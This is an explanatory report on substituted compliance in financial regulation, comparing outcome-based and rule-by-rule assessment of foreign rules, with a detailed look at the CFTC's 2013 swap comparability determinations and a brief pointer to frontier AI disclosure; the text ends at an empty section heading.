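# Outcomes-based and rule-by-rule assessment of foreign rules, from financial regulation to frontier AI disclosure

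## Why regulators accept compliance with foreign rules

Under substituted compliance, a firm satisfies one jurisdiction's rule by complying with a foreign rule that the jurisdiction's regulator has judged comparable. The practice is best known from finance, where firms in two countries often enter into a contract that both countries regulate. Related arrangements govern transfers of personal data and trade in food. In each case, the regulator making the decision (the assessing authority) has to examine the foreign rules and the supervision behind them (the assessed regime) and decide whether to accept them in place of its own.

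### A Frankfurt dealer under two sets of rules

Deutsche Bank has its headquarters in Frankfurt and trades swaps with clients in the United States. A swap is a contract between two parties to exchange payments that depend on an interest rate, a price or some other variable. A pension fund, for instance, may pay the bank a fixed rate of interest on a notional sum and receive a floating rate in return. US law divides this market between two agencies. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) regulates most swaps, including those on interest rates, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) regulates "security-based" swaps, such as those on a single company's shares or debt. The bank is registered as a dealer with both, according to its *Dodd-Frank Resource Centre*, a web page for its trading partners.

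At home, the bank must follow EU law, which national supervisors such as Germany's BaFin help enforce. The European Commission, the EU's executive, issues an equivalence decision when it finds that a non-EU country's financial regime achieves the same results as EU law. The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) gives technical advice on those decisions and recognises individual foreign clearinghouses.

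Most of the overlapping rules date from the financial crisis of 2007–08. *The CFTC's Cross-Border Guidance for Swaps and Substituted Compliance Regime* (Schwartz, 2013) recounts that before the crisis, dealers agreed swaps by telephone or electronic message without having to tell anyone else. In September 2009 the leaders of the G20, the group of large economies, agreed that by the end of 2012 standardised contracts would be traded on exchanges or electronic platforms where appropriate, reported to a central repository, and passed through a clearinghouse. A clearinghouse, or central counterparty, stands between buyer and seller. If one side fails, the clearinghouse must still pay the other what it is owed, and it collects margin (collateral) from both to cover that risk.

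Each jurisdiction then wrote these commitments into its own law, with its own details and at its own pace. The US law, the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, applies to swap activities abroad that have a "direct and significant" connection to US commerce. Schwartz gives the example of a trade between the New York head office of an American dealer and the Paris head office of a French one. If the EU claims as much reach as the CFTC, both sets of rules govern the whole trade. The parties may then have to pay to report the same contract twice in different formats, or may face requirements that make it impossible to comply with both sets of rules.

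Firms can also respond by avoiding each other. When the CFTC's clearing requirement took effect for many firms in October 2013, the agency had not yet decided whether to accept compliance with foreign clearing rules in place of its own. Schwartz, relying on press reports from those weeks, writes that some non-US firms stopped dealing with US swap dealers and that trading moved to the dealers' foreign affiliates.

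Regulators still have reason to be reluctant, because a foreign supervisor's failure can harm the country that relied on it. The International Organization of Securities Commissions (IOSCO, 2015), to which most of the world's securities regulators belong, listed this reluctance to outsource regulation among the main obstacles to cross-border arrangements.

### How a recognition decision comes about

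The procedure usually starts with an application. For German dealers in security-based swaps, BaFin applied to the SEC, which published the application with a proposed order in November 2020 and invited comments. Deutsche Bank commented that it expected to register its German entity the following autumn. In 2014, the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates financial reform for the G20, asked its members how they handle foreign rules on over-the-counter (OTC) derivatives, which are contracts such as swaps that parties trade directly with one another. Most replied that a request from a firm or its home regulator triggers the assessment, but none gave a firm timetable for finishing it, according to the FSB's *Jurisdictions’ ability to defer to each other’s OTC derivatives market regulatory regimes* (2014).

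The assessment itself has four steps in IOSCO's description, which draws on a survey of 37 regulators:

1. The assessing authority names the regulatory outcomes that matter, such as investor protection or lower systemic risk. The choice depends on who will use the arrangement. Australia's regulator, ASIC, leaves investor protection aside when a foreign firm will serve only wholesale clients, and looks at market integrity and systemic risk.
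2. It selects measures, meaning the features of the assessed regime that will serve as evidence of those outcomes.
3. It gathers material on each measure from the foreign regulator, firms, law firms and international organisations, often in translation.
4. It compares the material with benchmarks, which may be international standards or its own domestic law.

Assessing foreign rules takes skilled labour. To prepare an arrangement with the SEC on brokers and market operators, ASIC assigned one senior official to a desk study for two and a half months, then sent an executive to the SEC for another month.

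Alongside the assessment, the two authorities negotiate a supervisory memorandum of understanding. An authority that relies on a foreign supervisor gives up some direct oversight of the firm, and the memorandum restores part of that oversight. Typical terms cover access to information, visits to the firm's premises, notice of specified events and the protection of confidential data. In the FSB's survey, every jurisdiction with any power to rely on foreign rules required such cooperation.

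The decision is often narrower than the application. The assessing authority can accept some foreign rules and reject others, set an expiry date, or attach a condition that the firm or the foreign authority must meet. ASIC and the SEC had different rules on the treatment of retail clients, so they limited the Australian side of their arrangement to wholesale clients. Where their rules for Islamic investment funds differed, Hong Kong and Malaysia generally applied the stricter requirement, so a Malaysian manager selling in Hong Kong has to produce a prospectus in Chinese. In the EU, a draft equivalence decision passes through the Commission's other departments and a committee of member states before the commissioners adopt it, according to the Commission's reply in the FSB's *Jurisdictions’ authority and process for exercising deference in relation to OTC derivatives* (2014).

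Firms may then rely on the decision, though the freedom it gives them varies. A foreign dealer in the United States still registers with the American agency and answers to it. The CFTC (2015), for example, fined Deutsche Bank $2.5 million for failing to report its swaps properly over two and a half years. The EU at first gave foreign clearinghouses more freedom. A clearinghouse recognised by ESMA had to follow only its home rules, and EU authorities did not oversee it directly. A later reform imposed extra requirements on clearinghouses whose failure could endanger the EU's financial stability.

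Review is the last step and gets the least attention. Some authorities reassess every four or five years, while others wait for the foreign regulator to notify them of changes. Very few have a formal process for monitoring changes in foreign law, according to IOSCO's *Good Practices on Processes for Deference* (2020), and most reopen a decision only when something specific prompts them. The SEC revised its German order quickly, though. BaFin filed an amended application in August 2021, and the SEC amended the order in October, the month Deutsche Bank registered.

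### National treatment, recognition and passporting

Substituted compliance is one of several ways to regulate a foreign firm. IOSCO's 2015 report groups them into three types of tool, which differ in how much one regulator has to trust another.

Under national treatment, a foreign firm follows the same rules as a domestic one, whatever the quality of its home regime. Hong Kong, for example, requires a local licence from anyone who actively markets a regulated financial service to its public, even from abroad. The regulator does not have to study foreign law, and domestic competitors have no grounds to complain of favouritism. The drawbacks are that two authorities may supervise the same activity and some foreign firms will stay away.

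Recognition means that the host regulator assesses the foreign regime and then relies on all or part of it. Singapore recognises foreign investment funds unilaterally if the home country's laws and practices protect investors at least as well as its own. Recognition is mutual when both sides agree to rely on each other for the same activity. Australia and New Zealand have done this since 2008 for offers of securities, so an issuer can use one disclosure document, prepared under its home rules, in both countries. There are few figures on what firms gain, but ASIC surveyed ten participating firms in 2009, and those able to quantify their savings reported cost reductions of roughly 55% to 95%. The sample is tiny and includes only firms that chose to take part, and issuers' savings are not evidence of whether investors fared as well as before.

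Passporting, the most far-reaching form of recognition, lets a licence from one jurisdiction apply in all the others that have adopted a common set of rules. An investment fund authorised in one EU member state can sell to investors across the Union after its home authority notifies the other states, whose regulators have limited power to object. Such a system needs extensive harmonisation, which means making the rules themselves the same, and usually a treaty. Harmonisation alone does not produce recognition, however, because two countries with identical rules can each still insist on compliance with their own. They may have good reason to do so. As IOSCO noted, identical rules do not ensure that the other country supervises and enforces them adequately.

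Substituted compliance is hard to classify in this scheme. IOSCO's 2015 report treats it as a form of recognition, while the 2020 report places it under national treatment, as a way to reduce the duplication that national treatment causes. Both descriptions fit the Frankfurt dealer, which registers in the United States much as an American dealer would and may then satisfy particular US rules by obeying European ones. The US version is also unilateral. A comparability determination, the formal US decision that firms may follow certain foreign rules in place of American ones, does not oblige the foreign government to accept American rules in return.

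### Agreement on outcomes, without a way to measure them

International bodies use "deference" as the general term for one authority's reliance on another. At their St Petersburg summit in September 2013, G20 leaders agreed that jurisdictions should be able to defer to each other when the quality of their regulation and enforcement justifies it, "based on similar outcomes". They added that deference should not discriminate and should respect the home country's regime. The agreement does not require governments to defer, nor does it specify how similar the outcomes must be or how to establish that they are similar.

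A year later, 14 of the 19 jurisdictions in the FSB's survey, which counted the EU as one, had some ability to defer to foreign rules on OTC derivatives. Argentina, Brazil, China, India and Indonesia had none. Only Australia, Canada and the United States (through the CFTC) had arrangements in operation by July 2014. The number was small partly because many of the new rules were unfinished and some authorities preferred to wait until both sides had completed theirs.

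Most of the 14 jurisdictions told the FSB that they would not look for identical rules and would typically consider the outcomes or impact of the foreign regime. The European Commission called its assessment "outcome-focused". But several jurisdictions also consider the details of the foreign rules, and some consider matters that have little to do with the quality of those rules. The EU asks whether the other country has an effective system for recognising foreign clearinghouses, and Switzerland may refuse a firm whose home country shuts out Swiss firms. Some regulators told IOSCO that they consider possible retaliation before refusing a country.

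In 2020 IOSCO reported general consensus on the philosophy behind deference. It found that deference processes are typically outcomes-based, sensitive to risk, transparent and cooperative. They are also typically flexible enough for a foreign jurisdiction to change its law without losing recognition, provided it can show that similar outcomes continue. On that basis IOSCO set out eleven good practices, including explaining criteria in advance, granting partial or conditional deference where full deference is inappropriate, giving reasons for refusals, and allowing firms time to adjust if recognition ends. It presented these as options, which its members are not obliged to adopt.

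The practice that comes closest to defining an outcomes-based assessment lists what an authority could look at: the foreign legal framework, the nature of supervision, the capacity to enforce and cooperate, and any existing reviews against international standards. These features of laws and institutions may well produce good outcomes, but they are not outcomes themselves. The same is true of the eight "outcome measures" that IOSCO had collected in 2015, which range from analyses of foreign statutes to membership of international organisations and do not include investor losses or firm failures.

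Australia's central bank is a partial exception. When it advises on a foreign clearinghouse, it uses early assessments of that clearinghouse to compare observed outcomes with those in Australia. Direct evidence of this kind is scarce for a goal such as lower systemic risk, because the relevant failures are rare.

Regulators also disagree about how much weight to give each kind of indirect evidence. IOSCO found that some treat the level of foreign supervision as important while others do not assess it at all. It also found no consensus among them on which benchmarks to use or how many. The same foreign regime could therefore pass in one country and fail in another, even if both authorities call their method outcomes-based.

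As the two American agencies show, we can learn little about how a regulator assesses foreign rules from the label "outcomes-based". The CFTC announced an outcomes-based approach but applied it requirement by requirement, a combination Schwartz found puzzling. In its 2020 order for Germany, the SEC described a "holistic approach" that would not depend on requirement-by-requirement similarity.

An assessing authority must therefore decide whether to use an outcome test, a rule-by-rule test or some combination of the two. In an outcome test, it checks whether the foreign regime achieves the same regulatory outcome, even by different means. In a rule-by-rule test, it checks whether each domestic requirement has a foreign match. The record of recognition in finance, data protection and trade can help show which method leads to sound decisions, and for what kinds of rules. The same question now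 arises for frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, because both EU and US laws require them to disclose safety information.

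## What an outcome test and a rule-by-rule test each compare

An authority assessing foreign rules has to decide what to compare and how much of it to judge at once. People who argue about recognition often treat these as a single choice. For example, CBRF (2019), an industry forum on cross-border regulation, wanted authorities to judge equivalence by regulatory outcomes "rather than a line-by-line comparison of different legislative acts". Similarly, Edward Greene, then a general counsel at Citigroup, called for a "forest level" assessment instead of an "in the weeds" examination of each rule, as the law professor Pierre-Hugues Verdier (2011) notes in *Mutual Recognition in International Finance*.

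### The test and the unit of comparison

The test determines whether the assessing authority looks for the same text or the same result in the foreign regime. The authority can compare single requirements, categories of requirements (such as all those on record-keeping) or whole regimes. It can examine results one requirement at a time, for example, or match texts across an entire code and then give one verdict.

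Some simple notation makes the two tests exact. Let D be the set of domestic requirements under review and F the set of foreign ones. In a rule-by-rule test, the foreign regime passes if:

for every requirement d in D, there is a requirement f in F that matches d.

For an outcome test, let R(D) be the result that the domestic rules achieve in practice, on a scale where higher is better, and let R(F) be the result that the foreign rules achieve together. The foreign regime passes if:

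R(F) ≥ R(D) − t

Here t is the tolerance, the shortfall the authority will accept. Ethiopis Tafara and Robert Peterson, the SEC officials who proposed substituted compliance for foreign stock exchanges and brokers in 2007, allowed for such a shortfall. By Verdier's account, they thought a foreign system could be comparable even if it protected investors less extensively than US law, provided American investors seemed comfortable with the extra risk.

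Two tests and three units give six possible methods:

| Unit of comparison | Rule-by-rule test | Outcome test |
|---|---|---|
| Single requirement | Does this requirement have a foreign match? | Do the foreign rules achieve what this requirement achieves? (CFTC) |
| Category of requirements | Does every requirement in the category have a match? | Do the foreign rules achieve what the category achieves as a whole? (SEC) |
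| Whole regime | Does every requirement in the regime have a match? | Do the foreign rules achieve what the regime achieves as a whole? (European Commission) |

The three authorities in the table all describe their methods in terms of outcomes, but they work in different units.

In a rule-by-rule test, a regime needs the same matches for full acceptance whatever the unit of assessment. The unit only determines whether a missing match rules out acceptance for that requirement alone, its category or the entire application. In an outcome test, a larger unit can make full acceptance easier, because strong foreign rules on one matter may offset weak rules on another. A country with strict margin rules and light reporting rules might fail if reporting is assessed separately but pass if its regime is assessed as a whole. An authority can prevent this by naming reporting as a core element, which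 the regime must have whatever its strengths elsewhere.

Regulators have sometimes adopted the principle before deciding what unit to compare. While the CFTC was still designing its method, Commissioner Mark Wetjen said questions remained about its "scope and granularity", particularly for clearing, reporting and trade execution, according to GlobalCapital's *IDX Expo CFTC Says Detail Needed on Substituted Compliance*.

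### A record-keeping example

Suppose Northland requires securities dealers to keep their trade tickets, emails and recorded phone calls for five years so that investigators can reconstruct any trade from that period. Officials draw 100 past trades at random and reconstruct 96 of them. Northland sets a tolerance of three, so a foreign regime must score at least 93 to pass the outcome test.

Westland requires dealers to send every ticket, email and recording to a public archive by the end of the day, but does not require them to keep anything themselves. The archive holds the material for ten years. Officials there can reconstruct 98 of every 100 trades. Westland fails the rule-by-rule test because it has no retention duty to match Northland's, but it comfortably passes the outcome test.

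Eastland copied Northland's rule word for word, so it passes the rule-by-rule test. But it fails the outcome test because officials can reconstruct only 70 of every 100 trades. Its supervisor rarely inspects dealers, and many dealers delete recordings to save money.

Northland could try to catch Eastland by adding a supervision requirement to its list, such as a duty to inspect every dealer once a year. But Eastland could copy that duty too, and Northland would then need to know whether the inspections take place.

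Tafara and Peterson proposed that the SEC compare laws, regulatory philosophy and enforcement activity. In *Talking the Talk, or Walking the Walk?*, Ellig and Shadab (2009) objected that similar rules and activities can fail to protect investors where market conditions, government structure or culture differ, and that a country with different rules may protect them equally well.

### From the text of a rule to its final effect

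Before it can run an outcome test, an authority has to say what counts as the outcome. The possible answers form a ladder, which for Northland's rule looks like this:

1. **Text:** the law says that dealers must keep records for five years.
2. **Required conduct:** dealers store the records.
3. **Immediate output:** investigators can obtain a complete record of a trade.
4. **Final effect:** there is less fraud, and investors lose less money.

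Northland measured the immediate output. If it had measured conduct, Westland would have failed, because its dealers store nothing. If it had measured fraud, the result might have depended on factors unrelated to records, such as how many inexperienced investors each country has. If an authority defines the outcome as "dealers keep records for five years", its outcome test is in effect a rule-by-rule test.

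A regulator's activities are easier to observe than their results, but the results are closer to what the public cares about. Ellig and Shadab reserve the word "outcome" for benefits created or harms avoided, such as reduced fraud. They found that the SEC had seldom measured its outcomes by that standard. Its strategic plan for 2004–2009 listed detecting and preventing violations as outcomes, but Ellig and Shadab classed these as activities. In 2004 the White House's budget office rated the SEC's enforcement programme "Results Not Demonstrated" because it could not easily tell whether the agency was making progress without knowing how many violations occurred. Another SEC indicator, the percentage of households that own mutual funds, depends on much besides regulation.

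An authority may therefore lack a reliable figure for R(D) as well as for R(F). Ellig and Shadab observed that if the SEC used its existing indicators as the benchmark, almost any country with a growing, efficient securities market and basic public information about companies would seem to qualify. When they needed something to measure, they too turned to intermediate indicators. Those they suggested for company disclosure include the quality of corporate websites and the extent of analysts' coverage, which show whether information is available but not whether investors fare better.

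Howell Jackson of Harvard Law School met the same difficulty when he tried to compare how intensively countries supervise their markets. In a talk transcribed in ECGI's *Session 4– Comparative Law*, he considered three kinds of evidence:

- **Resources.** Budgets and staff numbers show whether a regulator has the means to act, and Jackson and a colleague found that countries with larger regulatory budgets for their size tend to have larger capital markets. But a regulator's spending is hard to isolate when it sits inside a central bank, and some of the US budget goes to goals, such as fighting money laundering, that other countries may weigh differently.
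- **Enforcement.** The United States brought far more cases than most countries relative to the size of its market. That could mean that its regulators solve more problems or that it has more crooks. Styles differ too: the SEC prided itself on winning 90% of its enforcement actions, while British regulators prided themselves on resolving 40–60% of theirs informally.
- **Market performance.** Economists can measure how far share prices respond to news about individual companies instead of moving together, which may indicate the quality of disclosure. The United States did best on this measure, and China and Poland did worst. Jackson warned that such measures have technical difficulties of their own.

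He concluded that no single measure captures regulatory intensity and that the SEC should look at several together. This is sensible, but an authority that does so must still decide what to do when the measures conflict.

The latest official endorsement of an outcome test came in a March 2026 speech by the SEC's chair, which CLS Blue Sky Blog published as *SEC Chair Speaks on Fostering Regulatory Harmony Between SEC and CFTC* (2026). He proposed applying substituted compliance between the SEC and the CFTC. Where one agency's framework "achieves comparable regulatory outcomes", he said, it should be capable of satisfying the other's overlapping requirements. He did not specify a unit, a rung of the ladder or a tolerance.

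### Wrongful rejection and wrongful acceptance

An authority can mistakenly reject a regime that works, as Northland would if it turned Westland away for lacking a retention rule. That leaves firms with duplicate costs. It can also accept a regime that does not work, as Northland would if it trusted Eastland's copied text, and this can cause harm that stays hidden for years.

Comparing texts is especially likely to lead to wrongful acceptance when enforcement is weak. Verdier notes that outsiders can read a country's laws more easily than they can observe the expertise, independence, integrity and zeal of its regulators. Those regulators may also be stricter when the victims are local than when they are foreign. The foreign government has some incentive to exploit this, because it gains access to another market but would have to pay for supervising its own firms properly.

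An outcome test can produce both errors if the measurements are poor. If Northland's officials had sampled 20 trades instead of 100, one missing file would have moved the score by five percentage points, which is more than the tolerance. The domestic benchmark can also be wrong. Ellig and Shadab note that Bernard Madoff ran his multibillion-dollar fraud through an SEC-registered firm despite numerous SEC investigations. An authority that assumes its own rules work may therefore hold foreign rules to a standard it does not meet.

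If the authority raises the tolerance t, it will reject fewer regimes that work but accept more that do not, and lowering it does the opposite. The authority needs better evidence to reduce both errors at once.

### The case for each test

The main argument for an outcome test is that a strict rule-by-rule test defeats the purpose of recognition. If a host country accepts only regulation identical to its own, Verdier argues, recognition amounts to harmonisation. Countries would have to go through the long negotiations that recognition was meant to avoid, and they would lose the freedom to adapt rules to their own institutions or try new ones. Another argument, which the G20 leaders invoked in 2013, is comity, the respect that one state owes to another's laws.

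Sean Griffith (2014), in *Substituted Compliance and Systemic Risk*, goes further and argues that differences between countries' rules make the financial system safer. Regulators often fail to foresee the next crisis. If they all adopt the same rules and those rules miss an emerging danger, every market is exposed at once, whereas different regimes limit how far the damage spreads. He would therefore have the United States accept any foreign regime that is equally effective at limiting systemic risk, the risk that losses at a few firms spread through the system. He also thinks the G20 should have set a standard for derivatives instead of prescribing clearinghouses. For example, it could have let countries regulate as they liked, provided their financial institutions could survive the default of their one or two largest counterparties.

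That standard is much more precise than "similar outcomes", which shows that an outcome test doesn't have to be vague. But officials would have to estimate the effects of a default that has not happened. If they all relied on similar models, they could all miss the same risks, just as they can with identical rules. A lenient outcome test would also make it easier for governments to weaken their rules to attract business, as Griffith acknowledges many writers fear they will.

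The case for a rule-by-rule test is mainly that its results are easier to predict and review. A foreign government can compare the two texts before it applies and see what is missing. After the decision, a court or a critic can check each claimed match. A general judgement about outcomes is harder to check, particularly if the authority does not publish its reasoning. In 2008 the SEC signed its arrangement with Australia based on what Verdier calls a relatively high-level comparability assessment. The agency had indicated that it would publish the results, but they did not appear to be available when Verdier was writing, about two years later.

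The OTC Derivatives Regulators Group, made up of authorities from the main derivatives markets, endorsed a "flexible, outcomes-based approach" but also wanted each authority to explain which factors it considered and how it applied them. CBRF, which also supports outcome tests, asked for common criteria. Such criteria make decisions easier to predict and review, but if they become too detailed, the authority ends up working through a checklist again.

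A rule-by-rule test may also leave less room for political bargaining. Ellig and Shadab thought that regulators could not easily specify an acceptable level of achievement in advance and would have to negotiate it as they learned about each other's markets. Interested firms would have good reason to try to influence the negotiation. Verdier recounts that US brokers and exchanges, which stood to lose business, opposed the SEC's recognition programme as unfair competition, while NYSE Euronext, which ran exchanges on both sides of the Atlantic, supported it. A fixed list of requirements leaves lobbyists less to influence, though they can still press officials on what goes on the list and how close a match must be.

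Jackson and Verdier both favour a mixture of evidence. In *A System of Selective Substitute Compliance* (2007), Jackson called Tafara and Peterson's idea "revolutionary" because the SEC had long expected foreign firms entering US markets to follow US rules, with small exceptions. He added the word "selective" because the SEC would accept only some foreign systems, after examining their supervision as well as their rules. Verdier thinks a comparison of regulatory objectives and core requirements is necessary, but would add figures on resources, enforcement and market results. Neither gives a formula for combining the evidence, so their approach depends heavily on the judgement of whoever applies it.

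Griffith objects to leaving that judgement to the agencies that wrote the domestic rules, because they are likely to regard their own approach as the right one. He considers giving it to the Financial Stability Oversight Council, a committee of US financial regulators, but suspects that its members would protect their own agencies' authority. The Federal Reserve has the expertise but might become too powerful. He favours a specialist court, modelled on the US Court of International Trade. Judges would be more independent than the agencies, but someone would still have to define the outcome and the tolerance before the court could review a decision.

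## How the CFTC judged six foreign swap regimes in 2013

On 20 December 2013 the CFTC approved eight comparability determinations, which let swap dealers in Australia, Canada, the EU, Hong Kong, Japan and Switzerland satisfy many of the new American swap rules by following their home rules. The notices describe an "outcome-based" approach that compares specific foreign requirements with specific American ones, though the CFTC rarely had evidence of what the outcomes were.

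### The guidance of July 2013

The policy behind these decisions comes from the CFTC's *Interpretive Guidance and Policy Statement Regarding Compliance With Certain Swap Regulations* (2013), which opens with cases of swap losses that crossed borders. These cases gave the agency good reason to fear wrongful acceptance of foreign rules. In September 2008 the insurer AIG nearly failed because of risks a subsidiary took through its London swap business. AIG had guaranteed the subsidiary's trades, and it avoided default only with more than $112.5 billion from the Federal Reserve Bank of New York and nearly $70 billion from the Treasury and the Federal Reserve. Ten years earlier, a Cayman Islands hedge fund managed from Connecticut nearly collapsed with $4 billion in capital and a swap book of more than $1 trillion.

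The guidance divides the rules for dealers into two groups. Entity-level requirements apply to the whole firm and include capital, risk management and the appointment of a chief compliance officer. Transaction-level requirements apply to individual trades and include clearing, margin, confirmation and daily trading records.

For transaction-level requirements, the CFTC offered substituted compliance only for trades with certain counterparties. A dealer in Frankfurt could follow EU rules when it confirmed a swap with the London branch of an American bank, but it had to follow US rules for a swap with a pension fund in Ohio.

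To qualify, foreign requirements had to be "comparable to and as comprehensive as" the corresponding American ones. The CFTC said it would consider all relevant factors, and named four:

1. how comprehensive the foreign requirements are;
2. their scope and objectives;
3. how comprehensive the foreign regulator's supervisory programme is;
4. the home authority's power to support and enforce its oversight of the firm.

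Under the guidance, foreign rules could be comparable without being identical. But the phrase "as comprehensive as" suggests a rule-by-rule test, because it can lead officials to check whether the foreign rules cover every point that the American rules cover. The last two factors should guard against a case like Eastland's in the record-keeping example. The CFTC did not assign weights to the four factors or set a tolerance for foreign rules that fell slightly short.

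### Four steps for each requirement

For each American requirement under review, the notices follow the same template:

1. describe the CFTC's requirement;
2. state its regulatory objective;
3. list the foreign provisions that the applicant considers comparable;
4. decide whether those provisions meet the objective.

For example, the CFTC assessed the EU's rules on portfolio reconciliation, in which two firms with many swaps between them regularly compare their records of each contract's terms and value and settle any differences. If one firm values a swap at $3 million and the other at $5 million, they will also disagree about how much collateral one owes the other. The CFTC's *Comparability Determination for the European Union* (2013) compares the agency's rule with the one in EMIR, the EU's 2012 derivatives regulation, and its technical standards.

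| | CFTC rule | EU rule |
|---|---|---|
| Stricter schedule applies between | Swap dealers and other major swap participants | Financial firms and large non-financial firms |
| 500 or more contracts | Every business day | Every business day |
| 51 to 499 contracts | Weekly | Weekly |
| 50 or fewer contracts | Quarterly | Quarterly |
| Lighter schedule applies to | A dealer's portfolios with anyone else | Portfolios with a smaller non-financial firm |
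| More than 100 contracts | Quarterly | Quarterly |
| 100 or fewer contracts | Yearly | Yearly |
| Disputes to report to the authorities | Over $20 million, after three business days (between dealers) or five (with others) | Over €15 million, after 15 business days |

The reconciliation rule's stated objective is to confirm the terms of swaps accurately and resolve disagreements about their value promptly, because margin depends on daily valuation. The CFTC called the frequency of reconciliation a "key component" of the rule. It then matched each EU provision to the American paragraph it "corresponds" to, and found the EU provisions comparable to the American rule and as comprehensive.

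The two rules set the same reconciliation frequencies but do not apply them to the same firms. EMIR treats a pension fund as a financial firm, so a European dealer with 600 swaps outstanding with a European pension fund must reconcile them daily, while the American rule would require this only quarterly.

The EU was more lenient about dispute reports. The thresholds were almost equal, since €15 million was then worth about $20.5 million, but EU firms could wait three to five times as long before telling their supervisor. The CFTC called the two reporting requirements similar and did not discuss the difference in timing. It could have argued that firms can settle a dispute quickly between themselves even if they report it later. It would have needed figures on how many disputes arise under each regime and how long they last to test that argument, and the notice has none.

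None of the notice's findings on EU trading rules cites an inspection or an enforcement case either, although two of the four factors concern supervision. The notice repeatedly describes the foreign standards as "generally identical in intent" to the American ones. Intent is easier to establish than effect because lawyers can infer it from the text of the rules.

### What the CFTC accepted and what it left out

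The main results were as follows.

| Jurisdiction | Granted | Excepted, declined or left undecided |
|---|---|---|
| EU | Compliance officer, risk management, monitoring of position limits, supervision of staff, business continuity, conflicts of interest, risk controls at clearing members, portfolio reconciliation and compression, trade confirmation, valuation terms in contracts, most daily trading records | Excepted: filing an annual compliance report with the CFTC, quarterly risk reports, prompt production of information for US regulators, recordings of oral communications, most other contract documentation. Declined: mandatory clearing, real-time public reporting, limits on restrictive clearing agreements |
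| Japan | Certain entity-level requirements, most contract documentation, daily trading records including recordings | Excepted: contract notices about US liquidation procedures and the effect of clearing. Undecided: mandatory clearing, trade execution, real-time public reporting |
| Australia | Compliance officer, risk management, monitoring of position limits, supervision of staff, business continuity | Excepted: annual compliance report, quarterly risk reports. Declined: limits on restrictive clearing agreements. No transaction-level finding |
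| Canada, Hong Kong, Switzerland | Certain entity-level requirements | No transaction-level finding |

An exception sometimes worked as a condition, so a dealer did not have to follow the whole American rule. EU dealers, for instance, had to send the CFTC an annual compliance report. If they did so and followed the EU's rules on compliance officers, the agency would generally treat them as complying with the excepted provision.

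Some exceptions concerned matters that no foreign country could be expected to regulate. The CFTC's *Comparability Determination for Japan* (2013) accepts most of the Japanese rules on contract documentation, but not as a substitute for a notice of each party's status under the Dodd-Frank Act's liquidation procedures. Japan has no reason to require a notice about American insolvency law. Assessing documentation as a whole could have allowed the CFTC to set this detail aside or make the notice a condition of acceptance.

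Other gaps arose because some rules were unfinished or not yet in force. The CFTC declined to assess the EU on mandatory clearing because the EU didn't expect its requirement to start until the third quarter of 2014. It could not assess any regime's capital rules because it had not finished its own. It also put off assessing rules on reporting swap data to repositories, and its staff issued two letters allowing some foreign dealers to delay that reporting, as Debevoise's *CFTC Comparability Determinations and No-Action Relief for Certain Foreign Swap Dealers* (2013) explains.

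Japan's clearing rules had been in force since November 2012, earlier than those in other G20 members. The CFTC considered the legal framework comparable to its own but made no determination, because the Japanese requirement covered fewer firms and products. It applied only to trades between large domestic institutions, in certain yen interest-rate swaps and certain credit default swaps on Japanese companies. The agency did not look beyond this difference in scope to how much of the risk in the Japanese market remained outside a clearinghouse, as an outcome test would have required. Its staff did, however, let members of Japan's clearinghouse continue clearing yen interest-rate swaps there.

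### Specific American rules and general foreign duties

The method was looser for entity-level requirements. American rules for dealers tend to list specific tasks, while European and Australian law often imposes a broad duty and leaves the details to the firm and its supervisor. Many of those broad duties would have failed a strict rule-by-rule test.

The CFTC requires dealers that are members of a clearinghouse to screen orders against risk limits, run stress tests at least once a week and test all their lines of credit at least once a year, among other things. The CFTC's *Comparability Determination for the European Union* (2013) on entity-level requirements compares these tasks with general European duties to identify risks, set a level of tolerance and maintain an independent risk function. No European provision it cites mentions weekly stress tests. But the European Commission and ESMA,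 which had applied on the EU's behalf, stated that the general duties would require every task on the American list, which they repeated almost word for word. The CFTC acknowledged that the European standards were less specific but accepted them, partly because of the applicants' statement.

Business continuity is a similar case. The American rule generally requires a dealer to resume operations by the next business day after a disruption, while EU law requires "timely" resumption. The CFTC stated its objective in terms of one business day, then found that EU firms must be able to carry out a recovery plan "in a timely manner". It did not say how long that was.

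For Australia, the CFTC had to find a match for its rule that dealers monitor their compliance with position limits, which cap a trader's holdings in a market. The applicant submitted guidelines on the risk limits that firms set for themselves. The CFTC rejected the guidelines because its rule concerns limits set by regulators and exchanges. It instead accepted the general duty of Australian firms to take reasonable steps to ensure that their representatives obey "the financial services laws", along with a similar duty on banks. It did not explain why these duties would extend to US position limits.

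The CFTC could also be strict. It excluded recordings of phone calls and other oral communications from its finding on EU trading records because the EU was still negotiating a recording requirement. It accepted Japan's requirements on the same point. Japan's supervisory manuals call for 24-hour recordings of traders' calls, and its regulator assured the CFTC that dealers also had to record other forms of communication before a trade.

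The determinations therefore depended heavily on how the applicants described their home country's law. The CFTC's *Comparability Determination for Switzerland* (2013) lists the bank UBS as the applicant, and its *Comparability Determination for Australia* (2013) lists the Australian Bankers Association. The Bank of Tokyo-Mitsubishi UFJ applied for the Japanese transaction-level finding. The banks stood to save money if the CFTC found the foreign rules comparable. The agency let foreign regulators correct the descriptions and warned that a determination based on an inaccurate description might not be valid.

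Many of the EU's entity-level provisions come from MiFID, a directive on investment firms that each member state had to write into its own law. The CFTC also relied on the applicants' assurance that national laws reproduced the directive without material change, instead of comparing German or French statutes with American rules. If that assurance was wrong for a country, the affected findings would not hold there.

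### "Essentially identical" rules in staff letter 13-45

Five months before the determinations, the CFTC's staff examined some of the same European rules by what sounds like a stricter test. On 11 July 2013 they issued no-action letter 13-45, in which they undertook not to recommend enforcement against firms that met its terms. They found that the EU had adopted rules "essentially identical" to the CFTC's in areas such as confirmation, portfolio reconciliation, portfolio compression, valuation and dispute resolution. Where both sets of rules applied to a swap, a firm that complied with EMIR would therefore comply with the corresponding American rules.

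In December the CFTC said that the letter had informed its analysis but that the letter's standards were distinguishable from "comparable and comprehensive". It did not explain the difference. In ordinary English, a rule that is essentially identical to another is also comparable to it, so the December findings on reconciliation, compression and confirmation are little evidence of how the CFTC would treat a foreign rule that pursued the same goal by different means. The cases of weekly stress tests and next-day recovery are better evidence, because the texts differed in those cases.

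Even finding rules "essentially identical" required judgement. For compression, in which firms replace a group of similar swaps with a smaller number, the American rule requires dealers to have procedures for periodic exercises "when appropriate", whatever the size of the portfolio. The EU rule requires firms to consider an exercise at least twice a year, but only if they have 500 or more uncleared contracts with the same counterparty. A dealer with 400 such contracts would have a duty only under the American rule. The rules match closely for the largest firms, which the staff had in mind, but less closely for smaller portfolios.

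### A deadline, a dissent and a later chairman's criticism

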